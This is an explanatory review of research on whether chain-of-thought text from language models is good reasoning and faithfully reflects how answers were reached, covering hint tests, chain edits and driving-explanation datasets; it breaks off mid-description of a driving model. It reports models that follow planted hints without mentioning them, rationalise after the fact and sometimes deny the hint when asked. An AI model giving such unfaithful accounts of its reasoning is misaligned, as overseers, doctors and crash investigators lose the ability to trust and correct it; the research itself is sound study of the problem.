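# Chain-of-thought explanations in driving, mathematics and medicine: their quality and their faithfulness

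## What is a chain-of-thought explanation, and what would make it good or faithful?

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 cm from Pythagoras's theorem, adds the three lengths, and then answers 30 cm. Models built for medicine write similar text about a scan or a set of symptoms, and some models built to drive cars write a line or two about the road along with the path they plan. People tend to read this text ("the chain" for short) as the reason for the result. This makes two separate assumptions, that the chain is good reasoning by the standards of its field and that it reflects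 how the model reached its result.

A language model produces text in pieces about a word long or shorter, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece, which is a problem when a task needs many steps, and more of them in harder cases. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can get around this limit by writing down partial results and using them in later steps, for as long as the task requires. The chain of thought can therefore serve as working memory as well as commentary.

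Users can get a chain by asking for one, but models also learn to produce chains in training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model further to imitate example outputs, such as worked solutions or a driver's commentary. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, developers score these with a rule, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics the score often depends only on the final answer, so training rewards any chain that ends in a correct one, as Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) note in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. In this basic form, neither method compares the chain with the computation that produced the answer.

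The answer can depend on the chain, but it doesn't have to. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe two routes to the answer, one straight from the question and one from the question through the chain. The question is still part of the input when the model writes its answer, so it can influence the answer by either route or both. Asked for the square root of 144, a model may write "144 = 12 × 12" and then "12", yet Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which the answer stayed at 12 after researchers deleted that step, presumably because the model had memorised the fact. On a harder problem the direct route may fail, and the model then has to rely on the chain. Researchers can run experiments of this kind because the chain is ordinary text. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an introduction from a Canadian research institute, points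 out that a model restarted from an edited chain cannot tell the edit from text it wrote itself.

### Convincing, faithful and good

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations for language software in general: plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. Their example is a system with an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to produce a text for each decision. The texts will sound right because the component learned to imitate human explanations, but they need not reflect how the system made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning,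 in which case a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to provide.

Even experts therefore cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. They would have to know already how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against yes-or-no verdicts, because every explanation approximates the model and loses information, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They prefer to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or kind of input.

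The quality of a chain is how good it is by the standards of its field: whether it is correct, grounded in the evidence, coherent and complete. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the many criteria in use into four. A chain is grounded when its statements about the scene, problem or patient are true of the input. It is valid when its steps contain no errors, and coherent when no step relies on something that earlier steps didn't supply, such as a number that was never derived. Utility is whether a step helps towards the right answer. A chain can meet one criterion and fail another. "A pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I speed up" may be grounded, but the inference is bad. Some rubrics still merge criteria. The one in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) gives a single mark out of five for steps that are both correct and grounded in the problem.

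Much of the literature uses "faithfulness" to mean an aspect of quality. Lee and Hockenmaier found that the word most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps. In the 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues called a chain faithful only if its reasoning was also correct. They no longer strictly require this in the 2026 revision, because a model can reason incorrectly, and a chain that accurately reports that reasoning is still faithful.

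### A pedestrian at the crosswalk

Suppose a driving model takes in camera images and produces a planned path along with its written reasoning. It writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I slow down", and the car brakes. The model could write the same words in four different situations.

| | Faithful chain | Unfaithful chain |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning | A pedestrian is stepping out. The model detected the pedestrian, and that made it brake. | A pedestrian is stepping out. The model braked because the brake indicator on the dashboard was already lit. |
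| Bad reasoning | The crosswalk is empty. The model took a signpost for a pedestrian, and that mistake made it brake. | The crosswalk is empty. The model braked because it had been braking a moment earlier, and it wrote about a pedestrian because its training examples often mention one at a crosswalk. |

Driving models do pick up causes like the indicator light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a classic case in which a model learns to drive by imitating a person, from images that show both the road and the dashboard. A hazard makes the person brake and also lights the indicator, so in the recordings a lit indicator is followed by braking, and the model may learn to brake whenever the light is on. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, attribute this to a training method that ignores cause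 and effect. They found such errors in realistic driving settings, and also found that giving the model more information can make it perform worse. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists both the copycat problem, in which a model repeats the previous action, and the inertia problem, in which a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. These papers are evidence that such causes exist, but they don't show how often they lead to braking in a model that also writes a chain of thought.

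Someone who can see the road can check whether there is a pedestrian, and so whether the sentence is true. Checking whether it is faithful requires changing something, for instance erasing the pedestrian from the image and seeing whether the car still brakes. If the indicator light was the cause, the car will still brake. This true but unfaithful chain is arguably the most dangerous of the four, because it would pass any review against the video, and the fault would show only when a pedestrian steps out while the light is off. The model that mistook a signpost has written something false, but an engineer who reads it learns where the fault lies. Barez and colleagues describe the opposite case, also hypothetical, in which a car's vision system registers a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign. The chain reports no obstacles ahead, and the engineers debug the wrong failure.

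*FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of chains that experts labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and defines two ways for a chain to be unfaithful. In post-hoc rationalisation, which the paper calls post-hoc reasoning, other causes have already fixed the answer and the steps are there to justify it. The chain still appears before the answer on the page, but the model writes it after the answer is fixed. For example, the pedestrian sentence is a rationalisation if the indicator light had already caused the decision to brake. A spurious chain has steps that look coherent but lack a causal connection to the question or to the answer, as in "the road is dry, the shops are open, so I slow down". Shen and colleagues treat gaps and contradictions as signs of a spurious chain. These are a reasonable clue but not proof, because a gap in the text is primarily a flaw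 of quality, and the model may really have jumped from one step to the next just as it wrote.

### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that reports

A chain can also improve a model's results without reflecting how the model reaches its decisions, even when the chain contains no reasoning at all. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which adding filler such as dots let models solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after training suited to the filler. In other work, models trained on random or corrupted chains did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Some of the benefit apparently comes from the extra computation that the added text allows, regardless of what it says.

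In ordinary chains, the mismatch between the text and the model's internal process is often in timing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when a model's internal state commits to an answer with when the answer appears in the text, across nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. The two times often differed, mostly because the model kept writing steps after it had committed. Such a chain may still raise accuracy, but it does not show when the answer formed.

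Du and colleagues tested individual steps of mathematical solutions by restarting models from each step fifty times and counting how often the new continuation reached the same final answer. In one solution, two steps introduced a check for errors in almost the same words, but one had no effect while the other raised the chance of reaching the model's (correct) answer from about 52% to about 94%. They also found that with a small model's longer "thinking" mode switched on, 61% of solutions were likely to come out right from the first step onwards, up from 24%. Du and colleagues interpret this as problems being effectively solved before the response begins. That seems too strong, because each restarted continuation included its own written reasoning. A high chance of success at the first step therefore shows that no single step of the original chain was decisive, but not whether the model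 could have reached the answer without writing any chain.

### Who can check a chain

The quality of a chain is easier to check in some fields than in others. Software can verify a line of arithmetic or a formal proof by rule. In driving, a recording shows whether a pedestrian was there, but deciding whether slowing down was the right response takes some judgement. Clinical claims are harder to check, because although a quoted blood value can be compared with the patient's record, experts usually have to judge whether it favours one diagnosis over another, and they may disagree. Nwadike and colleagues would use mechanical checks wherever they exist and rubric-based judging elsewhere, treating the judging as weaker evidence.

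Researchers rely on chains of thought at least as much where the chains are harder to check. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% of them based a method or a safety argument on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 40% among medical papers (14 of 35) and 38% among papers on autonomous systems (14 of 37). The exact shares are uncertain because these groups are small, and the 2025 version of the paper counted 17 of 27 for autonomous systems. Both versions still put medicine and autonomous systems above the average.

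Where experts do the grading, the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who both approve of most chains will often agree by luck. Suppose two doctors grade 100 chains. Both call 70 sound and both call 10 unsound. On the other 20 they disagree, 10 each way, so each doctor has called 80 sound. They agree on 80% of the chains. But two doctors who gave out "sound" at random, 80% of the time, would already agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68%. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

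κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If each doctor had called only half the chains sound, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. A high kappa means that the graders apply the same standard, but it does not show that their grades measure faithfulness, since two doctors may agree perfectly on how convincing a chain is.

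### Is a chain an explanation?

According to Barez and colleagues, a chain of thought is not by itself an explanation, which they define as an account of why and how the model produced a particular output. To count as one, a chain must meet three conditions. First, its steps must matter. If one can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step explains nothing. Second, the answer must come from the steps. If someone inserts the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the triangle question and the model answers 32 cm without mentioning that line, the written steps are not why it gave that answer. Third, the chain must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal operation. Barez and colleagues see a structural reason why models fall short of this. A language model computes many things in parallel and often has several routes to the same result,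 while a text goes one step at a time and can follow at most one of them. They want anyone who offers a chain as an explanation to test it first and report the results.

Zaman and Srivastava accept the point about parallel computation but draw a different conclusion from it. They argue that a linear account of a parallel process must leave something out, so a chain that omits a cause may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In many of their experiments, chains that never mentioned a planted hint still carried part of the hint's effect on the answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks only the more practical question of whether chains contain enough information for developers to monitor models. Its experiments suggest that they might. METR prefers to think of the chain as a scratchpad that the model uses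 rather than as a story about the model's reasoning.

Barez and colleagues concede that on hard tasks the chain may be part of the computation itself. A doctor can check a diagnosis against a textbook argument even if the model reached it by copying a similar case from its training. They worry that the doctor will trust the argument too much, and that it will hide errors that only the model's actual process would expose. Much of the dispute seems to depend on what the reader wants the chain for. A developer who monitors thousands of chains benefits if a bad motive shows up in a fraction of them. A crash investigator needs to know what caused one particular manoeuvre, and if the chain omits that cause, it hardly matters whether the chain is called incomplete or unfaithful.

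## How can one test whether a chain reflects how the answer was reached?

Researchers test faithfulness by editing either the question or the chain and holding the rest fixed. They check whether the chain mentions an edit to the question, or whether the answer changes after an edit to the chain.

### Planting a hint in the question

In a hint test, the researcher adds something to the prompt that influences the answer, so one cause of the answer is known. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. The researchers showed models several sample questions before the real one, with the options reordered so that the right answer to each sample was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the real question, but their chains gave other reasons for choosing it. Across 13 sets of hard reasoning tasks, biases of this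 kind cut accuracy by as much as 36%.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains before answering. The company compares the hint to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions from general exams and graduate-level science. The procedure was as follows:

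1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, chosen at random.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed and landed on the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain acknowledges the hint.

The six kinds of hint were a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, an answer key in the question's metadata, the answer an automatic grader expects, a stolen answer key, and a reordering of the options. Without the reordering, which adds no text that a chain could mention, 10,276 cases passed the third step. The chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained almost none of the difference. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often (79.4%) and their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%).

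The result also depends on which text is tested. A reasoning model writes a long thinking text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The hint was mentioned only in the thinking text in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer text in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who sees only the answer text would miss most of the acknowledgements.

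A hint test can show that a chain left out a cause that affected the answer. It can't detect the omission of causes that nobody planted, such as a lit brake indicator or an unstated shortcut in a mathematical solution, and a chain that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else. The third step also adds some noise, because almost any change to a prompt can change the answer when the model was close to giving a different one, and sometimes the new answer will match the hint by chance. A chain that doesn't mention the hint is then counted as unfaithful even though the hint had no effect. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would show how often this happens.

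*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate from a study of 11 models and 9,154 trials. With an ordinary prompt, only 20.7% of responses mentioned the hint. But this figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. Leaving out a hint that had no effect isn't unfaithful, so the figure isn't comparable to Young's 69.7%.

Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies said yes. This doesn't show that the omissions were deliberate, as Mehta concludes, because the question was still in the conversation and the model could find the hint by rereading it. Mehta concedes that asking about hints may itself prompt a yes. The counts are also hard to reconcile, because they include 317 trials in which a model followed the hint, left it out and denied it when asked, but the reported rates allow only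 about 33 denials. Perhaps the models in those trials said they had seen the hint but denied that it influenced them.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they reported hints (21.8%). Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100% in the main experiment, but in a control experiment the models also seemed to report hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. That second figure is probably too high, because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so even a reply saying that the model noticed no hints counts as a report. In another experiment, the same instruction raised the rate at which models followed wrong hints from 29.5% to 53.2%.

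### Editing the chain

Other tests change the chain but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a large assistant model's chains in four ways, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Each type of edit was meant to rule out one way a chain could be unfaithful.

The simplest test is to truncate the chain. In one study, researchers cut it after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after five, the last four did not change it and may be post-hoc rationalisation. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

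They also inserted mistakes into the chain and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When they changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as when the chain was truncated.

The other two edits test for reasoning that the words do not convey. If the chain helps only by giving the model more room to compute, a string of dots should help as well. Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole chain with dots and saw no gain in accuracy, though filler has helped in other experiments, particularly after models were trained to use it. A chain might also carry information in its exact phrasing, as a kind of code. When Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the chains, accuracy stayed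 about the same.

Researchers make similar edits to the chains of driving models and compare the planned paths, and they remove steps from clinical chains to see whether the diagnosis changes. In every field, a changed result shows that the model can use the chain's text, but not that the original chain named every cause. An unchanged result is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the chain, corrected an inserted mistake, or used the chain when it was present but reached the same result without it.

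Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their chains on most tasks, and suggest that a model relies on its chain more when it cannot do the task without one. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small models lists of facts about made-up words, so the models could not have memorised the answers, and had them follow a path of two to six links, writing down each link. The larger model (4 billion parameters) depended on its written steps more than the smaller one (1.7 billion), whose dependence fell sharply as the path grew longer. This is the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues found about model size, but it fits their explanation.

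Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane mainly set out to compare two ways of changing a step. First, they replaced one written word with another, and the larger model's final answer changed to the one the new word implied in 88.2% of cases. Second, they left the text unchanged but replaced the model's internal numbers at that step, called activations, with those from a run in which the step really was different. This switched the answer in 76.9% of cases. They conclude that text edits overstate how far the answer depends on the chain, perhaps because the model rereads a transcript that has visibly become inconsistent. But the replacement method may account for part of the gap, since even replacing the activations for the underlying fact in the question switched only 83% of the answers.

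### Measuring lost confidence

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). A language model gives every possible next piece of text a raw score, called a logit. The margin between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's score serves as the model's confidence:

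LD = (score of right answer − score of best wrong answer) / S

Here S is the typical spread of that model's scores. The researchers take a chain that led to a right answer, corrupt one step (for example "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" becomes "15 × 2 = 32 eggs"), delete everything after it, and measure the margin again. Then

NLDD = (LD of clean chain − LD of corrupted chain) / |LD of clean chain| × 100

If LD falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. Zero means that the corruption had no effect, and a value above 100 means that a wrong answer now scores higher than the right one. A negative value means that the model became more confident after the corruption. S is the same number in both LD terms and cancels out, so any comparability between models comes from dividing by the clean margin, although Ye and colleagues attribute it to S.

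Ye and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems per task. On school arithmetic, the average NLDD was about 96 for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder and 61.5 for Gemma. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was 20.6 for Llama, 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52.5 for Gemma, although each model got at least 99% of the puzzles right. They call Gemma's chains on these puzzles post-hoc rationalisation. But a model that ignored its chain would score near zero, whereas Gemma's negative score means that its confidence rose when the chain was changed. The chain therefore had an effect, though not the expected one.

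The deletion makes the scores hard to interpret. Corrupting step 2 of 8 also removes steps 3 to 8, and the model's confidence may fall because those are missing. Ye and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that a low score may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough. They suggest replacing the corrupted step and keeping the rest. The same caution applies to their "reasoning horizon", the point of greatest influence, after which steps supposedly add little. They put it at 70–85% of the way through the chain, but in their results it ranges from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16.

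### Judging one chain at a time

Most of these experiments produce an average for a model or a task, but a doctor or a crash investigator has to judge a single chain. Shen and colleagues built FAITHCOT-BENCH for this problem. It contains 1,183 chains from four models, on questions in logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning independently labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, then checked each other's labels and discarded any chains they could not agree on.

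The experts called 389 of the chains unfaithful, most often because steps were missing. A right answer was a poor guide to faithfulness, since the experts labelled 185 of the 790 chains with right answers unfaithful and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers faithful. Cohen's kappa between the two experts ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the field. That is very high, but it measures their agreement after discussion and after unresolved cases were removed, so it doesn't show how often two experts working separately would agree.

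Shen and colleagues then ran eleven detectors on the chains, two of them simple baselines. They scored each detector by F1, which is high only if the detector finds most of the unfaithful chains and raises few false alarms (100 is perfect). On average across the four models and four fields, random guessing scored about 32, the tests that edit the chain or the question scored between 34 and 45, and the best detector scored about 62. That detector is a model judge, a language model that reads another model's whole chain and decides whether it is faithful. It did much worse on chains from Gemini 2.5 Flash than on those from the small open models.

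These scores do not show that reading a chain works better than experimenting on it. The experts had to go by visible signs, such as gaps, contradictions and selective explanations. A model judge looks for the same signs, which gives it an advantage at predicting the experts' labels. If editing a smooth and complete chain shows that the answer didn't depend on it, the benchmark counts that result as a false alarm. The labels are probably better evidence of how suspicious a chain looks to an expert than of what caused the answer.

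### Is DeepSeek-R1 39% faithful or 95%?

The result of a hint test depends on how one decides whether the chain acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scores the same DeepSeek-R1 chains at 74.8% with one classifier and 94.8% with another. Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but their study used subtler hints and possibly an older version of the model.

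Young applied three classifiers to the 10,276 cases. A keyword search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4%. When a panel of three model judges reviewed the chains the search had missed, the total rose to 82.6%. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, reviewed all the chains and found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

Suppose a model switches to option B after a hint that a professor suggested B. Its chain mentions the professor's suggestion, works through some chemistry, and concludes "I also arrive at B". The keyword search accepts this chain because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 tends to reject it because it presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer and the professor's suggestion as a coincidence. With hints of this kind, the search and panel accepted 883 chains that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only two that it accepted.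 The two methods agreed on 56.5% of all chains with such hints, but the kappa was just 0.06 because the search and panel accepted nearly everything.

Young regards both readings as defensible. The stricter one seems better for testing whether a chain reflects what produced the answer. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so a chain that credits independent analysis is probably leaving out the cause. Still, no human labelled the cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judges only how the text reads. The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of twelve with the search and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range.

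### Silence need not be concealment

Zaman and Srivastava regard many chains that omit a hint as incomplete rather than unfaithful. They ran other tests on chains that had failed a hint test. When they replaced such a chain with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one small model. In those cases the model had been using the chain, even though the chain never mentioned the hint.

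They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through such chains. Let p(question, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted chain) − p(original question, original chain)

The "hinted chain" is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original question and chain. If adding the hint to the question but keeping the original chain raises this to 40%, the direct effect is 30 points. If keeping the original question but swapping in the hinted chain raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect in every small model and task they tried.

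This is good evidence that the chains affected the answers, but weaker evidence that they accurately describe how the model reached them. A model that has already chosen the hinted option may write a persuasive case for it without mentioning the hint, and that case would also sway the model when pasted under the original question. Such a chain would still fail the standard set by Barez and colleagues, who require a chain to disclose every critical cause.

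Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model that omits the hint in one chain will often mention it if asked again. They sampled many chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint. For one model, with the professor hint, this chance came close to 90% at 16 attempts. But the chance rises with k whenever the rate of mention is above zero. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16. It is more telling that the chance hardly rose in the small models for hints in metadata or visual marks, so the omission looks systematic there. In any case, a user normally sees only one chain.

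Their judge was also weak. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. They repeated the three-dots test on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the result held.

### When either of two steps is enough

Deleting one step at a time seems a natural way to find the steps that matter, but it fails when a chain repeats itself. Suppose a model has to multiply 347 by 28 and cannot do it without writing. Its chain does the calculation twice:

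- Step A: 347 × 30 − 347 × 2 = 10,410 − 694 = 9,716
- Step B: 347 × 20 + 347 × 8 = 6,940 + 2,776 = 9,716

| Steps left in the chain | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 9,716 |
| B only | 9,716 |
| A only | 9,716 |
| Neither | A wrong guess |

Suppose a chain contains two steps, A and B, and either is enough for the model to reach the right answer. Deleting only one changes nothing because the other remains, so a test that deletes single steps finds no effect for either and makes the chain look irrelevant to the answer. Yet the model fails when both are deleted. A test that starts from an empty chain and adds one step does detect their effect, since either step alone takes the model from a wrong guess to the right answer.

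Real chains seem to contain many redundant steps. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), a judge read solutions to mathematics problems with one step removed, and for more than 90% of the steps it still reached the same answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting, rewording or otherwise altering a single step mostly had no effect, and attributes this to models recovering the answer from other steps. The wording of the prompt accounts for only part of the redundancy. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) puts the redundant share of a chain at 46% with a standard prompt and 32% when the prompt asks for concise reasoning.

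*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which relies on step removal, acknowledges that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step disrupts at most one of them. Deleting steps in combination addresses this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the chain. A chain of 20 steps has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so researchers have to choose which to try. Even deleting the whole chain may not reveal that the model was using it, because a model that can also answer straight from the question will still give the same answer.

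Each kind of test therefore has a conclusion that is easy to draw and may be wrong.

| Test | What researchers edit | What they observe | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | The question | Whether the answer moves to the hinted option, and whether the chain mentions the hint | The chain omits the hint, so the model is concealing it; or the chain mentions it, so the rest is faithful |
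| Truncation | The end of the chain | Whether the answer changes | The answer stayed the same, so the model never used the missing steps |
| Inserted mistake | One step, after which the model continues | Whether the answer changes | The answer changed, so the original chain named the real causes |
| Filler | The whole chain, replaced with dots | Whether accuracy holds up | Dots don't help, so the words must report the real reasoning |
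| Paraphrase | The wording | Whether accuracy holds up | Rewording changed nothing, so the chain leaves nothing out |
| NLDD | One step, with all later steps deleted | How much confidence the model loses | Confidence fell, so the corrupted step was the cause |
| Single-step deletion | One step, with the rest kept | Whether the answer changes | No single step matters, so the whole chain is decoration |
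| Expert or model judge | Nothing | Gaps, contradictions and selective explanations | The chain reads well, so it is faithful |

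## How are step-by-step explanations made for driving?

Driving models learn to write explanations mainly from examples that pair a recording of a drive with text about why the car acted as it did. The recording shows the road and the car's motion but not the reasons, so researchers have to get the text elsewhere. They have used people paid to watch the recordings, rule-based programs and larger language models. Each source introduces its own errors, which the trained model can learn.

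### From commentary to chains

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built an early collection of explanations called BDD-X from 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, about 77 hours of footage. They paid online workers who knew US driving rules to watch the videos and imagine themselves as driving instructors. The workers typed what the driver was doing in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). The two parts together average 13.8 words, according to *X-Blocks* (2026).

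Kim and colleagues concede that these texts are often rationalisations, because the writers only watched the drive. A driving model has no human driver to ask for the reasons. To tie the explanations more closely to the model's decisions, Kim and colleagues linked two networks, one that drives and one that writes, and trained the writing network to rely on the same parts of the image as the driving network. If a green light made the car accelerate, the text should then be more likely to mention the light. But the writing network learned its sentences from people's guesses about a different driver, which is close to the case that worried Jacovi and Goldberg.

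A single sentence also leaves out most of what a driver takes into account. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a graph of questions and answers about one moment on the road. Perception questions are about what is in the scene, prediction questions about what each object may do next, and planning questions about what the car could safely do. The answers lead to a description of the car's behaviour, such as driving slowly straight ahead, and then to its trajectory, a series of future positions. The questions form a graph because one answer can depend on several others. For instance, how to deal with a sedan may depend on an earlier answer about a pedestrian.

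DriveLM has two versions. One covers 4,871 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and people wrote most of its answers, about 91 per frame. The other has about 1.6 million question-and-answer pairs from the driving simulator CARLA, where a rule-based program drives the car. Software turns the simulator's data and the rules the program applied into sentences, so these sentences can give the program's real reasons for its actions. A language model trained on them may learn the wording without making its own decisions for the same reasons.

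Later datasets put the stages into an explicit chain. One of them, DriveCoT (2024), also uses CARLA. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) describes DriveCoT's baseline system as predicting both the reasons and the controls. According to the survey *Chain-of-Thought for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the system considers possible collisions, traffic signs, the vehicle ahead and the road, and first checks for hazards that call for emergency braking.

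For *DriveLMM-o1*, Ishaq, Lahoud and colleagues (2025) applied ten question templates to nuScenes scenes and had OpenAI's GPT-4o draft the reasoning and answers. People then corrected or discarded each draft, leaving more than 18,000 examples for training and 4,633 for testing. Training a general vision-language model on the training examples raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 54.9% to 62.4%, and its reasoning score from 71.6 to 75.2 out of 100. GPT-4o scored the reasoning by comparing each chain with a reference that had started as a GPT-4o draft, so some of the gain in that score may come from imitating GPT-4o's style. The model only answers questions about driving, so the results don't show that its reasoning would improve a planned path.

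### Vague advice and sunny weather

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, criticises the chains of thought for driving that were available at the time. Some give vague advice, such as to be cautious around a pedestrian, without naming an action. Others mention details that did not affect what the car did, such as sunny weather or wide roads. Others refer to events the car could not yet have seen, because whoever wrote the chain had access to the whole video.

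Suppose a car slows for a bend, and three seconds later a child runs out from behind a van. A labeller who has watched the whole clip may write that the car slowed for the child. A model trained on many such examples may learn to write about children who are not in its images. NVIDIA calls this "causal confusion". De Haan and colleagues used the term differently, for a driving model that learns to act on the wrong cause.

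### Chain of Causation

NVIDIA built its own dataset, Chain of Causation, with 700,000 video segments. Each label consists of a driving decision, its causes, and a short text that connects them. The decision can include at most one of seven fixed options for speed (such as yielding, or following the vehicle ahead) and at most one of eight for steering (such as changing lanes, or moving over slightly within the lane). The list of causes is open, but labellers include only those that motivated the decision. If the car is third in a queue at a red light, they should name the stopped car ahead and not the light.

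The procedure also tries to keep labellers from marking anything that happens later as a cause. For most events, they first mark possible causes using only the two seconds of video that end half a second before the car starts to change its behaviour. They then watch the next six seconds to see which decision the driver made. A second person checks every label, and experienced auditors also review 10–20% of them.

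People label only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, software finds moments when the car's motion changes, and a vision-language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 writes a label for each, using video from before and after the change and the path the car took. The model is prompted to look for causes in the earlier video, but the later video could still influence its choice.

NVIDIA checked the labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its answers agreed with human ones 92% of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form text on causal relationships, but this comparison favours them because the questions cover the parts that their format requires.

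### From camera images to a planned path

Alpamayo-R1 combines a vision-language model, which writes the chain, with a smaller network called the action expert, which plans the path. It works as follows:

1. An encoder converts recent camera images into a form that the language model can process, and the system adds data on the car's recent motion.
2. The language model writes its chain, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers.
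3. The action expert receives the language model's stored internal state for the images, the motion data and the chain. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of accelerations and curvatures.
4. A simple model of how a vehicle moves converts this sequence into 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart.

Each refinement in the third step follows the same rule:

new controls = old controls + δ × v(old controls, observations, chain)

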